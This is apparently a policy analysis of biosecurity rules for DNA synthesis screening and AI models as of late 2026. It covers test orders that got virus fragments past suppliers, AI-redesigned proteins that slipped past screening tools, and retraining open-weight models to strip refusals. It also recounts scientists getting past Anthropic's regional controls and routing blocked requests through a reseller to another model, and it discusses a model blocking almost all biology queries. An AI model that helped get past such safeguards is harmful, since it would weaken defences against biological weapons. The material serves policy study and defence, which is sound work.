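| US synthesis policy, November 2026 | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | Buying synthetic DNA or a benchtop synthesizer | Before | Buyers without federal funding have no duty |
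| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Placing such a model on the EU market | Before, with incident reports after | Covered |
| SB 53, California | Developers of frontier models, mainly the largest | Training or releasing a model above the compute threshold | Before, with incident reports after | Covered |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Much the same | Before, with incident reports after | Covered |
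| Biosecurity Law, China | Organisations and individuals in China | Biotechnology research, according to its risk | Before and after | Covered |
| Generative AI measures, China | Providers of services to the public in China | Offering the service | Before, mainly for content | Covered |
| US federal commitments on AI | Companies that agree to them | A company's own promise | Before | Covered if the company agrees |

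The two American policies of 2026 are the only binding rules here that depend on federal funding. The AI laws cover private companies because those companies build most of the models the laws address.

### A model that gives expert-level help

Suppose a wealthy, privately funded company in California trains a general-purpose model above both compute thresholds. Its own tests show that the model can give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company plans to sell access in the United States and Europe, and no user has yet asked the model a dangerous question.

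None of the American rules on biology applies to the release. The company has no pathogen, so the Select Agent Program does not cover it. It has no federal grant, its work is computational, and it neither sells nor buys DNA. It knows of no attacker and does not intend to help one, so it commits no crime under 18 U.S.C. 175. The Biological Weapons Convention obliges the United States to prevent the development of biological weapons, but it gives no one the authority to order this company to do anything.

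Two rules bind the company at this stage, and both are specific to AI. The EU Act requires it to assess and reduce the risk. If it signed the code, it must also finish a full assessment before the European launch and use the result to decide whether to go ahead. The Commission could demand safeguards or have the model withdrawn. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its assessment when it releases the model, but California cannot stop the release on the ground that the model is dangerous. If the company's framework promised not to release such a model without certain safeguards, breaking that promise could cost it up to $1 million, which is small beside $500 million in revenue. The test result alone would probably not be a reportable incident, since the statute defines incidents mostly in terms of harm or loss of control.

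If the company had trained its model with less computing power than either threshold, it would probably have no specific duty under any rule in the table before someone misused the model. A university with federal grants would have to follow the July 2026 policy in its laboratories, but the policy usually wouldn't cover its model. An AI company that made an organism to test a design would come under the Select Agent Program if the organism was listed, like any other laboratory, so an AI rule about handling the organism would be redundant.

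If a customer tells a company's chatbot about a planned attack, and the company reads the message and keeps helping, the company may be committing a crime under the general statutes. Once the customer takes a substantial step towards obtaining a pathogen, 18 U.S.C. 175 covers the attempt. From that point, existing criminal law is complete and its penalties are severe, and the remaining difficulty is detecting the attempt in time.

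Negligence law is the best candidate for a technology-neutral rule that already applies to the company, and the fear of a lawsuit may make the company cautious before anyone is hurt. But no court has to decide what reasonable care means for a chatbot until a victim sues, and Ball's objection about damages larger than any company could pay applies here too. Negligence law and SB 53 may work better together, because a court can compare the company's conduct with its published framework, and a company that expects to appear in court has more reason to follow that framework.

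### Overlap among the AI rules, and pre-emption

The clearest duplication is among the AI laws themselves. From January 2027, a company that sells a large model in Europe, California and New York will have to describe its safety process under three laws and report incidents to three authorities. California ordinarily allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, while the EU Act requires a report without undue delay. One programme of tests could supply most of the content. The drafters have also tried to limit repetition. Signatories of the European code can refer to reports that the AI Office already holds, and California's SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incidents. The remaining burden falls on a few very large companies and is probably minor for them. It would grow if many more states wrote their own versions.

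Supporters of pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, usually cite that prospect. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The House text would have spared generally applicable laws that treated AI like other systems with comparable functions, in effect making technology neutrality a condition for a state law to survive.

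In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked officials to draft a bill for a single national framework that would override conflicting state laws. The order listed some subjects that the bill should leave to the states, including child safety and the states' own purchases of AI, but it did not list catastrophic risk. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

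Pre-emption could remove duplication without reducing protection if Congress replaced the state laws with federal duties at least as strong. Anthropic's framework shows what such duties might look like. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the company in the example could release its model in the United States with no specific statutory duty to assess or disclose the biological risk. The murder statutes, 18 U.S.C. 175 and the Select Agent Program would remain in force, but none of them would apply until someone other than the company acted.

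European law might still give Americans some protection. CSET thinks companies are unlikely to train a separate model for each jurisdiction, because training is so expensive. But a company could launch a model in the United States months before launching it in Europe, or turn on certain safeguards only for European accounts.

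## What checks on DNA orders catch and miss

Among technology-neutral measures, the screening of DNA orders has the broadest support, and the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed it in the open letter of June 2026. How much a safeguard on an AI model would add depends on how well screening works. In a test of what suppliers do in practice, nearly all of them shipped parts of a dangerous virus to an organisation that had no laboratory. Other tests covered only screening software, which is one of the tools suppliers use, and found that updated versions recognised most of the dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned.

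### How a supplier checks an order

A customer sends the supplier a sequence written in the four letters that stand for nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. Before making the DNA, the supplier compares the sequence with a database of known pathogens, toxins and other sequences of concern. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software checks both the DNA and the protein it would produce for similarity to entries in the database. Different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein, so the protein comparison can find a match that the DNA comparison misses.

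Screening software flags an order if its closest match in the database is a sequence of concern. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes screening as a rule-out test, meant to confirm with high confidence that an order is harmless, but in practice the software can only rule out known threats and their close variants. It also raises false alarms, because a regulated organism has many harmless genes along with the few that make it dangerous. A person with biological training therefore has to decide whether each flagged match matters.

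The supplier also checks whether the customer's institution is legitimate, whether the buyer is who they claim to be and whether the stated purpose is plausible. An order for part of a dangerous virus may be routine from a vaccine laboratory but alarming from someone with no laboratory. *Beyond sequence similarity* treats the customer check as an independent safeguard that cannot replace the sequence check. If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order and report it.

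The supplier also keeps a record of the order. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, guidance from the US health department's preparedness office, recommends that customers who pass on a sequence of concern verify the recipient and record the transfer.

### The American policy of November 2026

Suppliers began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology could be misused. Private developers wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and federal guidance followed in 2010. Epstein and colleagues describe this history as a series of reactions to events.

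The guidance was voluntary. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but the framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they screened. A May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

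NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms. Recipients of federal life sciences funding, including those who receive it through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

- submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that NIST has verified;
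- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to the authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A stretch of 50 nucleotides can encode at most 16 amino acids, the units of a protein, and most proteins have hundreds. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains research staff, the manufacturer, the provider and any reseller can meet the requirements jointly. The health department, working with the agriculture department, will publish a list of qualifying suppliers.

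In the largest change from 2024, someone other than the supplier will check the screening. NIST will write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also run adversarial tests on screeners and suppliers. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they could not resolve.

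The new policy is also stricter on benchtop synthesizers. The 2024 framework relied on a single check of the buyer when the machine was sold. Under the new policy, the machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Jobs are otherwise checked one by one, much as a supplier checks each order.

The penalties resemble those in the July 2026 research policy. They include up to five years without federal funding and exposure to fraud claims, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Buyers therefore have a strong reason to comply. Suppliers' main incentive is probably commercial, because those that do not qualify cannot sell to federally funded laboratories.

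The policy takes effect in phases over 340 days and will be in full force in October 2027, so nobody can yet measure its results. Three specialists gave *Science* favourable but reserved early reactions, which *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises in Chinese. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, considered the move from voluntary to verified screening a real advance. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) welcomed the policy and expected it to make misuse harder. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary but only one measure among many.

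Endy also pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". This is a serious weakness because no supplier can qualify until NIST has verified a screener. Esvelt expected much more work for biosafety officers at research institutions. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025) also warns that screening rules could burden institutions while adding little protection. The new policy moves some of the technical work from institutions to screeners, but universities still have to control what their researchers buy.

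### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Officials are meant to implement the policy in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for extending it beyond federally funded buyers. A future administration could also revise the policy without Congress's approval. A statute would be harder to reverse and could apply to every sale.

Two bipartisan bills would set standards for screening DNA orders. The Senate bill is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Cotton and Klobuchar, and its House counterpart is H.R. 10197. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, praises the Senate bill's ambition to make those standards comprehensive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them.

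The merged law that NTI describes would bind every provider, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, for sales to both American and foreign customers. The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would have clear authority to test screeners, including with AI-designed sequences.

H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, is narrower. It concerns NIST's work on technical standards and would not itself require suppliers to screen orders. The November policy already assigns much of this work to NIST, so the bill would now mainly give that work a basis in statute.

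None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. NTI is aiming for enactment early in the next Congress.

| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Whom it covers | Is screening compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | In force by stages until October 2027 | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | Yes, as a condition of funding |
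| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Pending in Congress | Suppliers, whether or not the buyer has federal funding | It would be |
| H.R. 3029 | Not enacted | Mainly NIST | No |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposal | Suppliers on the EU market | It would be |
| UK screening guidance | Published October 2024 | Users and providers of synthetic DNA | No |

The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act in December 2025. It would regulate the sale of risky synthetic sequences and benchtop machines throughout the EU, and its requirements would not depend on research grants. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before it can become law.

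Britain has relied on guidance, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* dates to 8 October 2024. The guidance applies to both users and providers, whether their funding is public or private, unlike the American national policy, which does not cover privately funded laboratories. But it carries no penalty, so a privately funded British laboratory is free to ignore it.

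American rules could still influence suppliers elsewhere. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that requirements for access to the US market may spread screening around the world through economic incentives, without a treaty. A European or Asian company that sells to American universities would need certification, and might find it simpler to screen all its customers. The paper also recommends using federal procurement rules and aligning American requirements with international standards. Alignment would make it easier for a supplier to satisfy several governments with one system. The incentive is weak for a foreign supplier that sells only in its own country.

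### When researchers placed test orders

In a test made public in 2024, MIT researchers overseen by Esvelt ordered DNA from 38 suppliers in the name of a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. Zakaria and colleagues report that 36 of the suppliers shipped pieces of the genome of a historical pandemic virus, and that together the pieces were enough to reconstruct it. Of the 13 suppliers that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry group committed to voluntary screening, 12 shipped.

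Consortium membership made almost no difference. About 92 percent of members shipped, compared with 96 percent of other suppliers (24 of 25). With so few companies, one more refusal on either side would have changed the comparison. The result still counts heavily against relying on industry promises, because members had promised to do more than the law required.

Suppliers could also have noticed that the sequences came from a known virus or that the customer had no laboratory in which to use them. A supplier that missed the match to the virus could still have asked harder questions about the customer. Few suppliers in the test checked both the sequences and the customer carefully, so the test doesn't show that careful checks are useless.

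The researchers knew far more about screening than a typical novice, so their success rate does not apply to every attacker. They also did not make a virus, and an attacker who received the same material would still need considerable laboratory skill. The test is strong evidence of how suppliers handled one kind of order from knowledgeable buyers before the November policy existed, but weaker evidence about the chance of an attack.

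The result also affects how much AI safeguards would add. In the earlier invented example, screening stopped 90 percent of the 60 attempts it covered. If it stopped only 5 percent, close to the share of suppliers that refused the test order, 97 of the 100 attempts would pass. Safeguards that independently stopped a quarter of all attempts would then stop about 24 more of the 100, instead of 11.5. Poor screening therefore strengthens the case for a second layer, but repairing the screening would help more, because raising its success rate from 5 to 90 percent would stop 51 more attempts.

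*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets out targets for such repairs. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. The MIT result suggests how far the industry may have to go, but NIST or another tester would have to use comparable orders to measure the change.

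A target for the share of companies that screen orders can also mislead. If 80 percent of companies screen, screening may cover less than 80 percent of attempts, because attackers do not choose suppliers at random. Monrad and colleagues recognise this problem and want policies and disclosures to leave a malicious buyer unsure which companies might let an order through. The government's plan to publish a list of certified suppliers conflicts somewhat with this goal, because the list that honest buyers need in order to comply also reveals which companies lack certification. The conflict would largely disappear if the law required every supplier to be certified.

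### AI-redesigned proteins

The MIT test involved a known virus. AI design software raises a different concern because it could produce a protein that works like a known toxin but differs enough from it that a screening tool would miss it. A team led by Microsoft researchers tested this possibility in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). They used openly available AI software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the variants through four screening tools, which could not detect them reliably.

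The researchers then worked with the tools' developers on updates, which the developers released to suppliers before the study appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The updated tools flagged an average of about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their function. That is a large improvement, but the figure describes sequences on a computer. Screening would not necessarily stop 97 percent of attackers, who might order something else or use a supplier with older software.

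The team also judged the variants by computer prediction, without making the proteins. *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* tested the question in a laboratory, using harmless proteins in place of dangerous ones. It found that the design models in common use in early 2024 could not yet reliably rewrite a given protein. The computer study may therefore have overstated the danger at the time. However, the models tested in the laboratory are now more than two years old, so the result is weak evidence about current design tools.

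In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether four tools with the earlier updates could detect short pieces of redesigned proteins, which contain less information for a tool to recognise. Without further changes, two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, which was better than the standard in the 2024 American framework. The other two improved after their developers upgraded them.

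This finding supports the threshold in the November policy, since at least two tools can already handle orders of that length. Verification matters because a rule that only required suppliers to use screening software would have treated all four tools alike, although two initially performed worse. Several members of Wittmann's team work for companies that sell screening or DNA, which gave them access to the tools but also an interest in the outcome. NIST's tests could provide a more independent comparison.

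Both software studies support technology-neutral rules. AI created a weakness in the screening of DNA orders, and the screening developers reduced it by improving their software, without any new duty on the makers of the design software. But this depended on researchers looking for the problem before an attacker exploited it. Wittmann and colleagues conclude from the follow-up that, despite the good results, new approaches to screening are urgently needed because the design tools will keep improving.

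### Gaps that a better law could close

The clearest gap is sales to private buyers, which nothing requires suppliers to screen. A supplier that sells to both universities and private companies may screen everyone anyway, and Esvelt hopes the November policy will have this effect. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to accept the expense. According to NTI, the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. A statute covering all sales, which major American suppliers have endorsed, would remove that disadvantage.

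Suppliers could close this gap without new technology by sending private orders through the same verified screeners. Congress could solve this problem more easily than the others that remain.

Legislators could also improve the rules on what suppliers share. A supplier normally knows only what a customer has ordered from it. The November policy sends flagged orders to federal authorities, which should help them connect separate warnings, but an order that no screener flags remains a private record. Esvelt considers some of the policy's important terms unclear and worries that a determined attacker could exploit the minimum length. The central verification service that Batalis described could let someone see orders across suppliers, but it would hold commercially sensitive information about unpublished research and would need strong protection.

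Machines already in laboratories are a harder problem. According to 王, Gronvall told *Science* that the policy covers only new benchtop synthesizers, while many older ones remain in use. The government encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back. Congress could fund a buyback, make owners register their machines or require updates where the hardware allows. Some owners would be hard to find, and an old machine may be unable to send each job for screening before running it. The gap should shrink as old machines wear out, provided every new one has the required controls.

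Congress cannot bind foreign suppliers directly, but it can set conditions for selling to American customers. The EU Biotech Act would cover another large market, and other governments would have to pass their own laws to cover the rest.

### Gaps that would remain

Even if every supplier screened perfectly, checks on orders would miss attackers who never place one. Gronvall objects that the policy focuses on synthesis and leaves other routes open, since biologists can alter DNA in many ways without building it from scratch. The Select Agent Program covers only some of those routes, and others rely on laboratory goods too common to control.

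Customer checks also depend on the supplier being able to tell malicious buyers from legitimate ones. A malicious scientist with a real laboratory, the right permits and a plausible project would pass. The risk of being traced through the supplier's records would not deter someone who did not care about being caught.

Another gap is scientific, because a screener can compare a sequence only with things already identified as dangerous. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that harmful constructs need not come from any pathogen, in which case the software would find no match in a list of pathogens. *Beyond sequence similarity* favours tools that predict what a sequence would do instead of looking for similar sequences. Better prediction would narrow the gap, and AI would probably supply much of it. A law could fund that research and require suppliers to adopt the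 results, but it could not make a tool recognise a hazard that biologists do not yet understand.

AI developers could make screening easier. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A supplier that detected the mark would know that a particular kind of tool had produced the design and could examine it more closely. The mark would not show whether the design was dangerous. Its absence would also mean little unless most developers used watermarks, and someone with an open-weight model might be able to switch the watermark off. To make watermarks dependable, legislators would need to require developers of biological AI models to include them, an AI-specific rule that would support a technology-neutral one.

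Gronvall would put more resources into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences against both natural and deliberate pandemics. If an attacker never orders DNA, an AI safeguard would help only if the attacker needed a model's advice and used a model whose provider could refuse the request.

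## Whom model safeguards reach

A safeguard on an AI model can stop only someone who would have used that model. Laws such as SB 53 and the EU AI Act press the largest developers to manage dangerous capabilities, but they cannot make an attacker choose a safeguarded model. A student with a chatbot account will probably encounter a safeguard, but a scientist who runs a downloaded model on a laboratory's own computers may never do so. A safeguard's effect also depends on how much the withheld help would have contributed to an attack.

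### What survives a download

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and some add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request, the service passes it to Claude Opus 5, which is weaker in biology and so gives less help.

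A classifier of this kind is separate from the model, so anyone running a downloaded copy could leave it out. Trained refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that someone can retrain an open-weight model at minimal cost, and that even well-meaning users sometimes weaken its safety training by accident.

Some models refuse only a minority of high-risk biology requests even before anyone alters them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies Reflection AI's open-weight model Beam, compares 13 models, most of them open-weight, on 398 such requests. Beam refused 64.6 percent and the strictest model 77.1 percent, but ten of the 13 refused 35.9 percent or less. Each request was a single message, so the test did not measure how the models respond when a user persists.

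The developer's account monitoring also ends when a user runs a copy elsewhere. But not everyone who has the weights can run them. Beam has about 501 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary personal computer, so many of its users would have to rent access to it from a hosting company. The host could monitor their accounts, but a law that placed duties only on developers would not cover the host.

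Verified access lets a company relax its safeguards for people it has checked. In 2025 Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers after reviewing their organisation's legitimacy and information security. OpenAI has a programme for selected institutions and considers their biosafety controls and what they plan to do. Such programmes serve no purpose once a model's weights are public, because anyone can then get an unrestricted version.

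Removing hazardous training data is the safeguard most likely to keep working after a model is downloaded, because its effect is in the weights, but further training may undo it. The developers of Evo 2, the successor to Evo, also left out viruses that infect humans. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers then trained the model on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to make one kind of prediction about the virus that causes COVID-19. ESM3, a protein model, could often reconstruct hazardous proteins even though its developers had removed related sequences. Researchers have also tried to alter the weights to make retraining less effective, but informed testers recovered some of the lost abilities. Chan and colleagues would treat that method only as a supplement.

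An attacker therefore needs time, computing power and skill to get around data removal. This is a real obstacle to an amateur but a smaller one to a laboratory. The obstacle would be larger if the attacker could not get the missing data, which is why Pannu proposes controlling a small set of sensitive biological data. Nobody can withdraw the virus genomes already published, so such a rule would mainly affect new results, such as measurements of which genetic changes help a virus spread. It would protect against open-weight models as well as closed ones, because developers could not train either kind on data they never had. It would also restrict scientists who do not use AI.

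Developers of specialised biological models can restrict the release of the model itself. Chan and colleagues consider control over access the most important safeguard, because monitoring and later corrections depend on it. Few developers seem to have used it selectively. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Its researchers examined 57 advanced tools closely, and 61.5 percent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was. A new rule on release could affect only later tools and new versions of existing ones.

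Safeguards on general-purpose models may help prevent misuse of some biological tools that are already public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can carry out some biological design work by operating specialised models, which makes those models usable by a wider range of people. An agent can refuse a request even though the biological model it operates cannot. This would protect against people who need an agent to use the tools, as long as the only agents capable enough run on a company's servers, but not against experts who can operate the tools themselves.

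### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public test of whether chatbots help beginners in a laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants came to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

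Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The judges did not know which group each sample came from. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, so the trial roughly measures the help that a perfect filter would have withheld.

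The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 chatbot users (5.2 percent) did, compared with five of the 76 people in the other group (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain.

The secondary results tend to favour chatbot users. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. Chatbot users also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that a chatbot made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible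 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants got useful instructions for growing cells but often got wrong answers when they asked which DNA fragments and reagents to use. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask a good follow-up question. For that reason, Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university training in biology to gain more, but the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

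The low completion rates make the main result hard to interpret, because they left the trial with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the chatbot group would finish the core tasks. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their forecasts, which Hong and colleagues report as 12 and 27 percent, were also too high.

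The trial also did not test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. It is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn large numbers of beginners into competent virologists, but it does not rule out a modest effect, which might matter if millions of people have access to them.

Newer models have overtaken every model in the trial. At the start, participants could use Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and GPT-5 was available for only the last two weeks. The finding that novices struggled to use good advice may hold for longer than the finding about how good the advice was.

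### What developers say about their 2026 models

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. Anthropic's cards use two biological thresholds, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as meeting the lower threshold but not the higher one, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July 2026 it also treated Opus 5 as meeting the lower threshold. In June it had judged that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

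According to the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic thinks that the model without safeguards could give significant uplift to well-resourced actors. If that is right, a filter on the best models withholds something valuable from an organised group or a state programme as well as from a novice. But the company inferred this from pre-release tests, and no one has observed such a group using the model. A company may also treat a threshold as met because it can't rule the danger out.

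Reflection AI ran a newer trial with people before releasing Beam. It recruited 20 participants without scientific training and gave them five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Specialists scored the plans, and nobody did laboratory work. Reflection AI reports that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but with ten people in each group, only a very large difference was likely to be.

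This trial had no group without AI, because the company wanted to know how much risk Beam would add to what was already available. That is a sensible question for a company deciding whether to publish a model, but a poor one for a government to rely on. Each model in a series could pass by being only slightly more helpful than the one before, while the total help available to an attacker kept growing.

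Open-weight models now do much better than most specialists on written tests. In Reflection AI's comparison, all 13 models scored between 48.3 and 61 percent on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, where 31 percent was enough to beat the median expert. These scores may not show how much the models help users in a laboratory. In the Hong trial, the 2025 models also beat experts on written tests, but the novices using them mostly failed at the laboratory work. Some researchers think the trial understates the danger. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis which argues that other writers have exaggerated how much a lack of hands-on skill holds people back, and that current models can guide a user accurately through difficult procedures. Repeating the 2025 trial with current models would do more to settle this disagreement than another written test.

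### Scientists who got round Anthropic's safeguards

Some evidence exists about who gets past model safeguards, though it doesn't concern known attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the details of the September disclosure that the Congressional Research Service summarised. In five cases, working scientists used Claude for work that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic does not accuse them of intending harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. In each case, someone had bypassed the controls that keep out users from regions the company does not serve.

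The classifiers worked in two of the cases. In one, they blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The request came through a reseller's platform that served dozens of life scientists, and the platform's developer arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude would not. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. In the other case, a researcher planning work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that most of the help was clerical.

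In the remaining three cases, the classifiers allowed most of the work. Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour, which the classifiers allowed because the project focused on weakening a virus. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so this research fell outside their scope.

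Anthropic's regional controls did not keep any of these people out, at least at first. Its content filters worked better on the topics they covered, although users could still take a filtered request to another company. A legal duty on all large providers would leave fewer permissive alternatives than one company's voluntary policy does, but it wouldn't remove models that people can run themselves.

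Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot reliably detect intent in expert work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help is through programmes for trusted users. The company runs such programmes and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the toxin cases support it, because the same request could come from someone developing a painkiller or a poison.

The five cases are a selection and can't show how much Anthropic failed to notice. The company also examined 30 days of activity it associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The evidence comes from real use rather than a test, which is unusual for this subject. It shows that trained scientists with institutional support will go to some trouble to use a better model, and that they often turn to another when it refuses.

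### How far behind the downloadable models are

The value of a refusal by the best closed models depends on how soon an equally good model can be downloaded. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. More recent estimates are shorter. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, gives a longer gap for cybersecurity.

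Neither 2026 figure is specific to biology, where the gap could be longer or shorter. The gap in usefulness to a biologist may also be smaller than the gap in ability, because Fable 5 passes restricted requests to Opus 5. An open-weight model only has to match Opus 5 to be as useful for those requests.

The gap may be small partly because developers train their models on the answers of better ones, a method called distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, and says the exchanges helped to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little biology. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model. These are one company's accusations against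 a competitor, but the general point about distillation doesn't depend on them. If developers train open models on the answers of closed ones, preventing unauthorised copying is also a biosecurity measure, and perhaps one of the few that could lengthen the gap.

### What refusals cost researchers

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company expected the block to affect many innocent people, but chose it over delaying the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 Anthropic announced changes that, in its tests, cut the number of biology requests passed to Opus 5, a weaker model, by about 85 percent. The changes mainly benefited students, doctors and people with health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and the company acknowledges that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug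 development".

Better classifiers may not solve this, because some harmless projects use the same steps as harmful ones. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug developed from components of snake venom. Making a live vaccine also requires growing the pathogen.

Developers usually accommodate legitimate researchers through verified access. Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in a scheme, developed with the US government, that lets life scientists use its Mythos-class models. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, and offers special access to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. A large pharmaceutical company can easily meet such conditions, but a small laboratory, or one in a country the developer does not serve, may be unable to and would then face the same restrictions as an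 anonymous user.

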